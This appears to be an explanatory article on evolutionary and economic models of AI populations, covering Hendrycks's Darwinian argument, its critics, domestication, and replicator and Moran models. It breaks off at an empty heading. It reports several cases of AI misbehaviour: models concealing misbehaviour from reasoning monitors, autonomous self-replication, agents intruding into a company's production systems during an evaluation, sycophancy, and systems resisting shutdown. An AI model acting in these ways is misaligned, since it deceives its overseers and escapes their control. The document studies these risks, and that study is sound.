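# Evolutionary and economic models of AI populations

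## Why model AI systems as a population?

Evolutionary and economic models of AI populations describe mathematically how the mix of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use changes over time. Developers release many systems side by side, customers adopt some and drop others, and engineers build new systems from the ones that did well. Biologists have used the mathematics of natural selection to study a roughly similar process for about a century. Economists have studied a related process, in which profit and loss shift business from some firms to others. Both theories describe the make-up of a whole population rather than the workings of any one member. Applied to AI, they can help address whether the systems that become common will be the ones that serve people well.

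In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition among companies and militaries will select for AI systems with selfish traits. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, responded by asking why anyone should jump to such an extreme conclusion before modeling it.

### Hendrycks's argument

*The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a chief executive who gradually delegates more work to an AI assistant. At first it drafts emails and suggests purchases. It does this well, so the executive hands over the whole inbox, then access to the bank accounts, then open-ended goals such as designing the next product. As months pass without an error, the executive supervises it less. Firms that delegate less lose ground to firms that delegate more, so the pressure to delegate persists even if nobody likes the result. Hendrycks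 expects the same pressure between nations.

Hendrycks then brings in natural selection. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin later restated heredity as resemblance in the traits themselves, and Hendrycks uses that version. The conditions don't specify genes or any other mechanism of inheritance, and they don't require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the culture.

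Hendrycks thinks AI systems easily meet the conditions. They vary because many developers build them and many customers adapt them. They inherit traits because developers fine-tune old models into new ones, imitate successful rivals, and reuse designs and training data. They differ in fitness because people copy some and abandon others. His everyday example is social media recommendation algorithms. Platforms keep and refine the algorithms that hold users' attention and discontinue the rest, so the more addictive ones accumulate.

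Finally, Hendrycks argues that selection tends to favour selfish AI systems, by which he means systems whose behaviour spreads them at others' expense, whether or not they intend anything. He reasons that a system willing to break a rule when nobody is looking has more options than one that never breaks it, and will sometimes do better. Similarly, a system that its owner can easily switch off will leave fewer successors than one that has become hard to do without. Hendrycks doubts that the usual biological sources of kindness will protect people. Animals help their kin and trade favours, but people are not kin to AI systems and may have little to offer them once the systems far exceed people in ability.

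The argument depends mostly on this last part. Lewontin's conditions imply that a population will tend to change, but not in which direction. If buyers reliably detect deceptive systems and drop them, for example, the population still has variation, heredity and differential fitness, but honesty spreads. Showing that AI systems will evolve to be selfish, and not just that they will evolve, requires facts about who does the copying and what they can see. Hendrycks supplies these mostly through examples.

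### Cowen's reply

Cowen responded to Hendrycks in April 2023 in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and he could not see what gave the argument so much force. Evolutionary biology and economics both have many formal models, and Cowen wanted one for this argument.

People spread the AI systems they like. Users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 and adopted the fifth version of the image generator Midjourney, so at least in the early days, AI systems will evolve towards what people like. Cowen doubted that most employers look for ruthlessness in an assistant, though some people may like it.

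People can also write contracts with AI systems. In economists' theory of such arrangements, one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) and sets the terms of reward. An agent that doesn't mind risk can take on all the gains and losses from its work, which gives it every reason to do the work well, and the principal may then get the best result available. An agent that dislikes risk needs some protection from it and will shirk somewhat, though it may still do a fair amount of work. If AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and Cowen pointed out that this brings the argument back to evolution.

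Both points hold only for a limited time, as Cowen acknowledged. The first seems secure for now. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also assumes that people will at first decide which systems get computing power, and therefore which ones multiply. But pleasing people is not the same as benefiting them. Hendrycks listed both usefulness and the mere appearance of usefulness among the traits that help an AI system spread. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) identifies no pressure towards domination in current AI development, but predicts selection for sycophancy, meaning flattering users and confirming what they already believe. Cowen's first assumption therefore belongs in the model, but it does not by itself show that he is right about the outcome. His second depends on what could count as a reward for an AI system, which he left open.

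More than three years later, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about missing models, describing the warnings about AI evolution as "largely made in the abstract".

### What a model adds

Lewontin's conditions are no substitute for a quantitative model, even in biology, because all of them can hold without the population changing. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) collects cases of this, including one from Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals differ in wealth. The two who reproduce most are among the richest and leave two offspring each, the two who leave none are among the poorest, and children's wealth is strongly correlated with their parents'. Yet the next generation has exactly the same spread of wealth as the last, because some children end up slightly poorer than their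 parents, by just enough to cancel the advantage of the rich. Finding this cancellation requires a calculation, not just a verbal description.

Suppose a hundred online shops each use one AI system to answer complaints. In eighty shops, the system works on a complaint until it has fixed the problem; call it the solver. In the other twenty, it has instructions to end conversations quickly; call it the closer. Owners who open a new shop or change supplier copy what other shops use.

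Solvers and closers are two types. A type is a class of AI systems that share an inherited trait, in this case their instructions. A lineage is one system together with everything that people or machines have copied, fine-tuned or designed from it. A lineage can include more than one type. If an owner copies a closer and rewrites the copy's instructions, the result may be a solver in the closer's lineage. The population share of a type is the fraction of the population that belongs to it, measured in a stated unit. Counted in copies, closers start with a share of 20 per cent.

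Fitness is the rate at which a type leaves successors in the next period. Suppose the closer looks cheap in the monthly accounts, so that each closer in use this quarter leads on average to 1.3 closers in the next (counting itself, if the shop keeps it), while each solver leads to 1.1. After one quarter there are 88 solvers and 26 closers, and the closers' share has risen to about 23 per cent. By the ninth quarter closers are the majority, although the number of solvers has also grown throughout. Fitness need not track usefulness to people. In this case, no owner set out to make customer service worse, but the customers, who would have preferred the solver, did none of the copying.

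A type's fitness also depends on its environment. Lewontin cites experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules that multiplied in a test tube. With an inhibiting chemical present, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Similarly, the closer would lose its lead if owners read customer reviews instead of the monthly accounts.

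Modeling the example requires deciding what to count, what successors inherit, and what causes a type to have more successors, all of which a verbal argument can leave vague.

The choice of what to count can change a model's conclusion. If each solver handles three times as many conversations as each closer, then in the ninth quarter closers make up 53 per cent of the copies but only about 27 per cent of the conversations, so whether they have taken over depends on which unit the modeller uses. Choosing a unit is harder in real cases. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mention OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem. If all of them ran on the same model, a modeller could count 10,000 individuals or one.

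Pilgrim and colleagues chose both what their AI agents could inherit and what they were rewarded for. Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for pay. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a language model before any task, so a successor could inherit only the prompt. Agents that ran out of money were replaced by new ones with altered copies of profitable agents' prompts. When the market fined wrong answers, the populations finished at 94 per cent accuracy. When it charged for the length of answers instead, they finished at 10 per cent. The model and starting prompt were the same in both cases, so the difference is a good reason to distrust any general claim about what competition does to AI systems.

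### When a conclusion depends on one number

A model can also show that a conclusion holds on one side of a threshold and fails on the other. In the shop example, some owners might read the transcripts each quarter and scrap any closer they find. If 10 per cent of owners do this, the average closer still leaves 1.17 successors against the solver's 1.1, so closers continue to spread. If 20 per cent do, the average closer leaves 1.04, and closers' share of the population falls. The break-even point is a little above 15 per cent. Someone who says that competition rewards closers and someone who says that owners will notice them are both describing this population correctly. They disagree about what share of owners check the transcripts and scrap closers, which could be measured.

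*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy of machines that produce both consumer goods and more machines, with each machine's software deciding the split. If buyers can read the software perfectly, machines that favour their own reproduction sell for low prices and die out. But with any imperfection, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and human consumption falls to zero, because a small enough shift towards reproduction is almost impossible to detect and still gives the machine an advantage. The danger arises in this model even though people and machines do not compete directly, as they do in one of the more contestable parts of Hendrycks's picture.

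Lo and Zhao find a gentler threshold. In their model, people help AI systems recover from failures and may give preference to systems that have benefited them. When people provide only this preferential help, selection favours no beneficial behaviour unless they identify beneficial systems with a minimum accuracy, even among systems that cannot recover on their own. Above that minimum, beneficial behaviour can spread if the systems still depend enough on human help. People's ability to tell types of AI system apart is therefore central to both models, but the models differ greatly in how much of that ability is enough. Their set-ups are too different for this to count as a disagreement about the facts, but it does suggest investigating how well people can tell AI systems apart.

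In October 2023, Cowen discussed an earlier draft of Ely and Szentes's paper in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He wrote that "we finally have a model of some of these claims" and listed the assumptions he would change. He would let costs rise as the machines multiply, which should slow them down, allow a richer set of contracts between people and machines, and consider machines that spread at the expense of other machines instead of people. In April he had been asking what the argument assumed. With a model, he could point to particular assumptions, and anyone who doubted him could change them and work out the result.

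Modelling a population does not supply the model's inputs. The growth rates in the shop example are invented, and a model that includes only solvers and closers gives no information about a third type that nobody has thought of. This is a serious limitation when the worry is about novel abilities. Hendrycks's verbal argument has the same limitation, though it is less visible there.

### The families of models

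Different families of models answer different questions. The replicator equation, the basic tool of evolutionary game theory, describes how each type's share of a population grows or shrinks, given the fitness of each type. The Price equation separates two sources of change in a population's average: the spread of some types at the expense of others, and the differences between parents and their offspring. Two-population models allow people's behaviour and AI systems to change in response to each other. Models of market selection describe which competitors survive when customers and investors choose where to put their money, and whether the survivors are the ones that served buyers best. Principal-agent theory, the source of Cowen's second assumption, describes how a delegated task gets done when the principal cannot fully observe the agent's work. It can treat a single principal and a single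 agent, but it involves a population when principals drop the agents that shirk and copy the ones that don't.

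## Do AI systems evolve in the sense that biological models assume?

Biological models start from a population already divided into individuals. A biologist who studies finches can count birds, tell parents from offspring, and take for granted that beak size passes down through genes. AI systems don't come divided this way, so before using these models, a researcher has to decide what the individuals are, how long a generation lasts, what counts as an offspring, how traits pass to it, and where new variants come from. These choices affect which systems count as fit, and occasionally whether the population counts as evolving.

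### What counts as fit in one model family

In an invented example, one developer has a family of two language models, Large and Small. In January, customers run 1,000 copies of Large on 8 chips each and 4,000 copies of Small on one chip each. By December they run 1,500 copies of Large and 12,000 of Small, but each copy of Large now takes up 24 chips because customers give it much longer tasks. Over the same year, outside engineers make 5 new models from Large and 60 from Small by fine-tuning, which means training a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) further for some special purpose.

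| Individual | Measure of fitness | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Copies in December per copy in January | 1.5 | 3 |
| Chip's worth of compute | Chips in December per chip in January | 4.5 | 3 |
| Set of weights | New models fine-tuned from it | 5 | 60 |

Small is twice as fit as Large if each running copy counts as an individual, but Large is 1.5 times as fit as Small if each unit of compute does.

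The individual could instead be a system prompt or a firm. If it is a system prompt, the model is part of its environment. When a shop replaces Large with a rival's model but keeps its old instructions, the prompt survives even though one copy of Large is gone. If the individual is a firm, both models could disappear without changing the number of individuals, as long as the developer stays in business.

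Probably no way of counting is correct in general, but some suit a question better than others. If the concern is a hidden flaw in Small, it makes sense to count sets of weights, because 60 other models may now share the flaw. Counting chips is better for finding out which model takes up most of the available computing power.

The length of a generation matters in a similar way. Suppose one developer releases a model every year, and each copy in use leads to three copies of the next release. Another releases a model every quarter, and each copy leads to only 1.5. The yearly model has twice the fitness per generation, but the quarterly one grows by a factor of about 5.1 over a year (1.5⁴), compared with 3 for the yearly model, so the quarterly model takes over.

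### How traits pass on, and where new ones come from

Engineers can copy a model's weights exactly, fine-tune them, or distil the model by training a new one to reproduce its answers. They can also imitate a rival's product from the outside. All of these methods can satisfy Lewontin's condition of heredity, but they differ greatly in which traits they pass on. An exact copy has every trait of the original, including those nobody knows about, while an imitation has only the traits that its maker noticed and managed to rebuild.

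In the shop example, each closer has 1.3 successors per quarter and each solver has 1.1, so closers eventually make up nearly the whole population if all their successors are closers too. Suppose instead that shops get their new systems by distillation, and that a fraction *u* of the closers' successors turn out to be solvers. Closers then multiply by 1.3(1 − *u*) each quarter, while the whole population multiplies by 1.1 + 0.2*c*, where *c* is the closers' share. That share stops changing when the two rates are equal, at *c* = 1 − 6.5*u*. If 5 per cent of the closers' successors lose the trait, closers level off at about 68 per cent of the population, and if 10 per cent do, at 35 per cent. Above roughly 15 per cent, closers die out, even though each closer still has more successors than each solver.

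New variants can also come from several sources. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, and the population adapts only because the better-adapted ones multiply. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn from their environment and pass on what they learned. In agent-directed evolution, they also generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. Lo and Zhao prove that Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if individuals with the best behaviour are rare at the start. Lamarckian adaptation doesn't depend on such individuals, because everyone can improve. Since developers routinely carry lessons from one model to the next, a purely Darwinian model of AI development could badly underestimate its speed.

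### One complete set of choices

In their paper on humans and AI, Lo and Zhao make all of these choices explicitly and list them in a table of correspondences, shown here with slightly simplified wording.

| In the model | In biology | In an AI population |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Organism | A fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model |
| Generation | Lifespan | One cycle of training and deployment, from a few months to a year |
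| Offspring | Number of descendants | Units of compute carried into the next cycle |
| Type | Heritable behaviour | A policy, which passes on as faithfully as its design allows |
| Systematic risk | Shared environment | Failures of shared weights, data, hardware or infrastructure |
| Environment | Habitat | Markets, energy and hardware supply, law, and people |
| AI generations per human generation | One | 25 to 120 today |

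The range in the last row comes from dividing a human generation of 25 to 30 years by a cycle of three months to a year. Lo and Zhao call a group of individuals that share a policy a "lineage", which would be a type in the shop example.

Their choice of individual would settle the puzzle about OpenAI's 10,000 agents by counting the compute they ran on, rather than the agents or the model they may share. It also assumes that individuals of the same type choose their actions independently. Suppose each member of a type tosses a coin to pick one of two actions, and only one action, determined by chance, works in each generation. Members that pick it leave four successors and the others leave none. If a large number of members toss their own coins, about half of them are right each time, and the type roughly doubles each generation. If a single toss decides for all of them, the type either quadruples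 or dies out each generation, and its chance of surviving ten generations is less than one in a thousand.

Lo and Zhao consider independence most natural for separately deployed copies, and only an approximation when several units of compute act together as one large copy. An appendix covers the extreme case, in which a whole type acts as one. They also note that one of their bounds, on the amount of helpful behaviour that selection can sustain, depends on how a generation is defined. They deserve credit for stating these assumptions clearly enough for readers to dispute them. But the table has no entry for traits that pass from one developer's systems to another's, which happens constantly in AI development.

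### Darwinian spaces

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. It places each population in an abstract space whose dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Some positions are paradigm cases of evolution by natural selection and others are marginal. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* brought this framework into the debate about AI. Its marginal cases include computer viruses, most of which spread at different rates without mutating, and empires, which grow and shrink but do not clearly reproduce.

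If the individuals are sets of weights, copying fidelity in AI development is very high, arguably too high. Cells with a nucleus make at most about one error per ten billion DNA letters in each generation, which preserves useful traits while still producing variation for selection to act on. Digital copies are normally identical, so copying errors supply almost no variation. Boudry and Friederich leave open whether errors or designers will supply most of it in future. At present, designers and the training they set up surely supply most of it. Fidelity is much lower if traits pass between models through distillation or imitation.

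Paradigm populations also change in small steps, whereas a developer can replace a model's whole architecture at once. This contrast has exceptions on both sides. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that a single mutation can give an animal an extra limb, and AI systems can change in small steps, as the prompts did in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market. How well an AI population scores on this criterion depends on whether its individuals are prompts or whole models.

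Animals inherit almost everything from their parents, while AI developers borrow from competitors, especially those that publish their models. Boudry and Friederich argue that this borrowing makes lines of descent hard to separate and weakens natural selection. That seems too strong, because borrowing can also help a particular trait spread faster. Bacteria borrow genes from distant relatives too, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how they become resistant to antibiotics this way, without waiting for the right mutation. Borrowing does make the family tree of whole systems less informative, but a modeller who finds that traits move between lineages can treat the trait as the individual, and selection can then be just as strong.

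AI systems depart most from the biological models in having intelligent designers, who can influence both which variants appear and which survive. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* emphasises how variants appear, because successors are designed rather than produced by random mutation. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of survivors matters more. They argue that even when variation is random, an intelligent selector decisively changes what gets selected.

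AI development is a marginal case of evolution, but the mathematics may still apply. The replicator equation requires types with different growth rates, whether a breeder or a predator causes the differences. But regularities that biologists have observed in paradigm cases, such as how common selfish behaviour is, cannot be assumed to hold for AI.

### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfish AI systems follow. They mainly compare AI systems with dogs, which also meet the conditions. People kill dogs that attack them, or at least don't breed from them, and most breeds have become meek and obedient. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it has escaped that control. By this definition AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which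 ones to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the paper, observes that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild.

On this view, Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, then draws conclusions about selfishness that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. The objection seems right. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the longer paper that sets out his argument, lists ten kinds of thing that meet Lewontin's conditions, including legal systems, and does not claim that all of them endanger people.

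Competition between companies might still push breeders into choices that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became much safer over the decades, even though both industries are competitive and dangerous. Airlines that neglect safety can lose passengers, face lawsuits and go bankrupt, as Pan Am did a few years after the Lockerbie bombing.

In the shop example, the closers are fully domesticated, since owners make every copy, yet they spread at the customers' expense. This suggests that people can control reproduction without knowing what they are selecting for. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin making a similar point about breeders: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Darwin also described unconscious selection, in which people change a breed simply by keeping the animals they like best, and this seems to describe a software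 market better than deliberate breeding does. Aviation became safer partly because a crash is hard to miss and investigators can usually find the cause, whereas a customer whom a closer has brushed off may just give up without the owner noticing.

The two sides also mean different things by "selfish". For Hendrycks, a system is selfish if its behaviour spreads it at others' expense, whatever it intends. Boudry and Friederich reserve the word for systems that have their own survival or reproduction among their unconditional goals, regardless of what their designers want. The closer is selfish only in Hendrycks's sense. Domestication may well be a good reason not to expect selfishness in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but it gives much weaker protection against the kind Hendrycks describes.

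A capable system might also work out what its designers are selecting for and conceal its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument risks being circular, because such a system must already be selfish. But evolutionary models describe whether a rare variant spreads, not how it first arises, and a system that conceals a fault by accident can spread as well as one that does so deliberately. Their other reply is better: concealed selfishness would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. Whether they would notice is an empirical question, and some evidence suggests they may not. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped revealing it in that reasoning.

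Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. An army, for example, could breed them for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. They also concede that blind selection could take over again if AI systems started copying themselves without human supervision and the copies varied. Many generations of competition among these copies would probably produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off, which they agree with Hendrycks would be a grave danger. Even then, they add, sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance.

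### The 2026 exchange

The virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry renewed the argument in a 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They define evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". According to the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, such systems may soon emerge from current trends. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without anyone's control. Their main recommendation, according to a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be centralised and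 complete.

This is very nearly the distinction between domesticated and feral, as Boudry pointed out in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). Both sides think uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, and neither thinks it has begun. In *Domesticated, Not Feral*, a letter to PNAS, Boudry mainly objected that the paper overstated how close uncontrolled evolution is.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, first replied that even breeding can go wrong. As systems grow more complex, people can test only their outward behaviour, and such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agreed about outward behaviour but noted that breeders had worked this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but it doesn't address rare failures. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a dangerous failure, its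 true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at the usual 95 per cent confidence), or 300 in a million uses. Breeders can tolerate the occasional vicious dog, but whether AI developers can tolerate their systems' failures depends on how bad the worst ones are, and breeding provides little evidence about that.

The disagreement about deception is partly about how to define it. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it evolves or emerges in training, gives AI systems leverage over people and could help them gain the ability to replicate. Boudry says that language models only appear to deceive. In biology, a successful deceiver's genes become more common, but he maintains that a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. One can define deception this way, but his claim about deployed models is factual and looks doubtful. If users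 prefer a model that flatters them, and its developer trains the next model on their ratings, misleading people affects what gets passed on. Boudry's own account of domestication, in which consumers help decide which systems flourish, also implies that what a model does to its users can affect its future.

On the timing, Müller and colleagues cite experiments from *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention* (2025) and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve, but think it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. This is a reasonable inference about capability, but the experiments give little evidence of how likely such copies would be to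 last outside the laboratory, where they would have to keep finding computers to run on while people tried to remove them.

They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the benefits of the technologies it holds back, and gives opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples. This disagreement is about how much to give up now to avoid a harm of unknown probability, so more data on AI systems or better definitions would not resolve it. Boudry nevertheless supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

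His reason is that a virus can do great damage without wanting anything. If so, much of the argument about whether AI systems will have selfish goals is irrelevant to judging the danger. The danger then depends on whether a variant that harms people can keep spreading, which neither a virus nor a closer needs a goal to do.

### Checking for an evolutionary loop

In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest that regulators investigate this by checking a deployed system for five properties: it can create new instances of itself; later instances inherit its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies; something modifies what they inherit; something, such as revenue, benchmark scores or success at evading removal, selects among the results; and the system can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

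Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market has three of these: inheritance, modification and selection. Its population therefore evolved in the sense that matters to modellers. But the agents did not create their successors, could do little besides arithmetic, and posed no danger.

Lo and Zhao recount that during a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI, about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is alarming evidence that the agents could reach the outside world, but evolution would also require some variants of the agents to persist and outnumber others.

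Much of the disagreement between Boudry and Müller and colleagues about timing is about how often all five properties occur together and how quickly that is changing. Nobody in the exchange offers a count. Rana and Singh propose requiring developers of powerful AI agents to record how prompts, memories, fine-tuned components and merged models descend from one another, which would make a count possible.

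## How does the replicator equation describe competition between types of AI?

The shop example used two growth factors, 1.3 for closers and 1.1 for solvers, to calculate how the closers' share would grow. The replicator equation does this calculation for any number of types, even when a type's growth rate depends on what the rest of the population is doing.

### From growth rates to population shares

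Let *n*ᵢ be the number of individuals of type *i*, and let *f*ᵢ be the type's fitness, expressed here as a growth rate per unit of time. The type then grows at the speed *f*ᵢ*n*ᵢ. Its population share, *x*ᵢ, is *n*ᵢ divided by the size of the whole population. The whole population grows at the average of the types' growth rates, weighted by their shares:

*φ* = *x*₁*f*₁ + *x*₂*f*₂ + …

The growth rate of a fraction is the growth rate of its numerator minus that of its denominator, so a type's share grows at the rate *f*ᵢ − *φ*. Multiplying this rate by the share itself gives the speed at which the share changes, d*x*ᵢ/d*t*:

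d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *φ*)

In the replicator equation, types of AI with above-average fitness gain share of the population and those with below-average fitness lose it. Only differences in fitness matter, so a boom in demand that adds the same amount to every type's growth rate does not affect how the shares change.

With two types, if *x* is the share of type 1, the equation simplifies to

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f*₁ − *f*₂)

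The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is small when either type is rare, so a takeover starts slowly. The growth rates of closers and solvers are ln 1.3 and ln 1.1 per quarter, which differ by about 0.17. If closers start at 1 per cent of the population, they are still below 4 per cent after two years. They take almost seven years to reach half of the population, but only about three more to reach 90 per cent.

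### A game between careful and corner-cutting systems

In evolutionary game theory, each encounter between two individuals gives both a payoff, and a type's fitness is its average payoff. Suppose AI systems build software in pairs, and each is either careful or corner-cutting. A careful system checks its own work and repairs whatever its partner gets wrong. Two corner-cutting systems produce software that visibly fails, and the buyer refuses to pay.

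| Payoff to | When it meets a careful system | When it meets a corner-cutting system |
|---|---|---|
| Careful system | 3 | 1 |
| Corner-cutting system | 4 | 0 |

If careful systems have a share *x* and pairs form at random, a careful system earns 3*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 + 2*x* on average, and a corner-cutting system earns 4*x*. The replicator equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*x*)

The right-hand side is positive when careful systems are in the minority and negative when they are in the majority, so any mixed population approaches half and half. Corner-cutting systems benefit from careful partners, but when there are too many of them they mostly meet each other. *Replicator Dynamics*, a textbook chapter, derives the same equation for animals that either share food or grab it. Sharers get 2 when they meet a sharer and 1 when they meet a grabber, while grabbers get 3 and 0. These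 payoffs differ from those for the AI systems, but the gap between the two types against each kind of partner is the same. In the chapter's example, a population with 60 per cent sharers has about 56 per cent after one unit of time, and one with 40 per cent has about 44.

Biologists also wanted a quick test of whether a common type can hold its position. John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed one in 1973, five years before Taylor and Jonker published the replicator equation. A type is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, once it is common, a small number of any rival type under consideration cannot displace it. Write π(A, B) for the payoff to type A when it meets type B. Then A is evolutionarily stable if, for every rival B, either

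- π(A, A) > π(B, A), or
- π(A, A) = π(B, A) and π(A, B) > π(B, B).

When a rival type B is rare in a population of type A, nearly every encounter is with A, so whether B can spread depends on how each type does against A. Payoffs against B matter only if the two types do equally well against A. In the software game, neither type can keep out a rare rival. A corner-cutting newcomer earns 4 among careful systems, which earn 3 from each other, and a careful newcomer earns 1 among corner-cutting systems, which earn 0 from each other. A third type that tossed a coin before each job, and was careful only on heads, would keep out rare rivals.

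If buyers cannot see the damage, they pay for the bad software too, and two corner-cutting systems earn 2 each instead of 0. A corner-cutting system then earns 2 + 2*x* on average, which is always 1 more than a careful one, so corner-cutting becomes evolutionarily stable and takes over. The average payoff in the population is 2 + *x*, which falls from 3 when every system is careful to 2 when none is. (It is also 2 in the half-and-half mix of the original game.) This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each system earns more by cutting corners, but all would earn more if all were careful. The table leaves out the buyers, who end up with faulty software, so the average payoff doesn't measure how well they do.

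If a regulator fines corner-cutting systems 1.5 per job, they earn 2.5 against careful systems and 0.5 against each other. A careful system earns 0.5 more against either opponent, so the careful type wins. Any fine above 1 has this effect if the regulator imposes it every time. If inspectors catch only one offence in four, the fine has to exceed 4.

### What the modeller has to choose

The most obvious modeling choice is the payoff table, since changing a single entry from 0 to 2 eliminated the careful type. Using payoffs as fitness also assumes that people make more copies of the systems that earn more. In a market, the natural payoff is profit, which raises further questions for models of market selection.

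The outcome also depends on which systems meet. The calculations above assume a well-mixed population, in which every system is equally likely to meet every other. Suppose instead that a fraction *r* of encounters are between systems of the same type, perhaps because owners of certified systems insist on certified partners, and the rest are random. If the damage is hidden and there is no fine, a careful system then earns 2*r* − 1 more than a corner-cutting one, so careful systems win whenever *r* is greater than one half.

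Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, found a similar effect among people who can use AI. Their types are three habits: using no AI, using it as a complement (for suggestions), and using it as a substitute that does most of the work. They assume that AI helps people copy the most skilled person around them with fewer errors but also makes the results more alike, and that both effects are stronger for substitutes. They simulated learning at many mixes of the three habits and used each type's average skill as its payoff in the replicator equation.

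In a well-mixed population, using AI as a substitute was the only evolutionarily stable habit. In a separate simulation, however, a population that used AI as a complement overtook one that used it as a substitute after 18 generations, because more varied results produce more exceptional performers for everyone else to learn from. The complement habit can spread when people mostly learn within their own group and groups compete. The effect sizes are assumptions (in the main comparison, substitutes halve both errors and variety), so the results show how such a trade-off would play out but are not evidence that people face it.

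The derivation also assumes that successors always belong to their parent's type. The replicator-mutator equation extends the model to allow exceptions by adding a table of the chances that each type produces each other type. This covers cases like the closers whose distilled successors were solvers. Copying can also mean imitation, where an owner compares results with another owner and tends to switch to whichever system did better. With two types, imitation leads to the same resting points, though usually at a different speed.

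Finally, the equation requires a fixed list of types and a population so large that luck averages out.

### What changes in a small population

In a small population, a fitter type can die out by bad luck. The standard model of this is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1958. The population has a fixed size, *N*. At each step, one individual is picked at random to be copied, with fitter individuals more likely to be picked. The copy then replaces an individual picked at random, with everyone equally likely. If no new variants arise, one type always ends up taking over the whole population, even in games like the original one, where the replicator equation predicts a lasting mix, but this can take an extremely long time in a large population.

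The main quantity of interest is the chance that a single newcomer's type takes over, known as its fixation probability. If the newcomer is always *r* times as fit as the residents, this chance is

(1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*ᴺ)

If the two types are equally fit, a single newcomer takes over a population of *N* with probability 1/*N*. A closer is about 1.18 times as fit as a solver, so one closer among a hundred shops takes over with a probability of about 15 per cent. Otherwise it disappears, although under the replicator equation it would always win. A less fit type can also take over by chance. A newcomer with 10 per cent lower fitness than the residents has about a 6 per cent chance of taking over a population of ten, but only about three chances in a million in a population of a hundred.

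Small populations are realistic when the individuals are the leading AI developers, since there may be only a handful. If five developers play the game with hidden damage, with payoffs as fitness, one corner-cutting developer among four careful ones takes over about 45 per cent of the time, and one careful developer among four corner-cutting ones about 3 per cent. If both kinds of newcomer appear equally often but very rarely, the population spends about a fifteenth of its time entirely careful, compared with none under the replicator equation.

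### Races between developers

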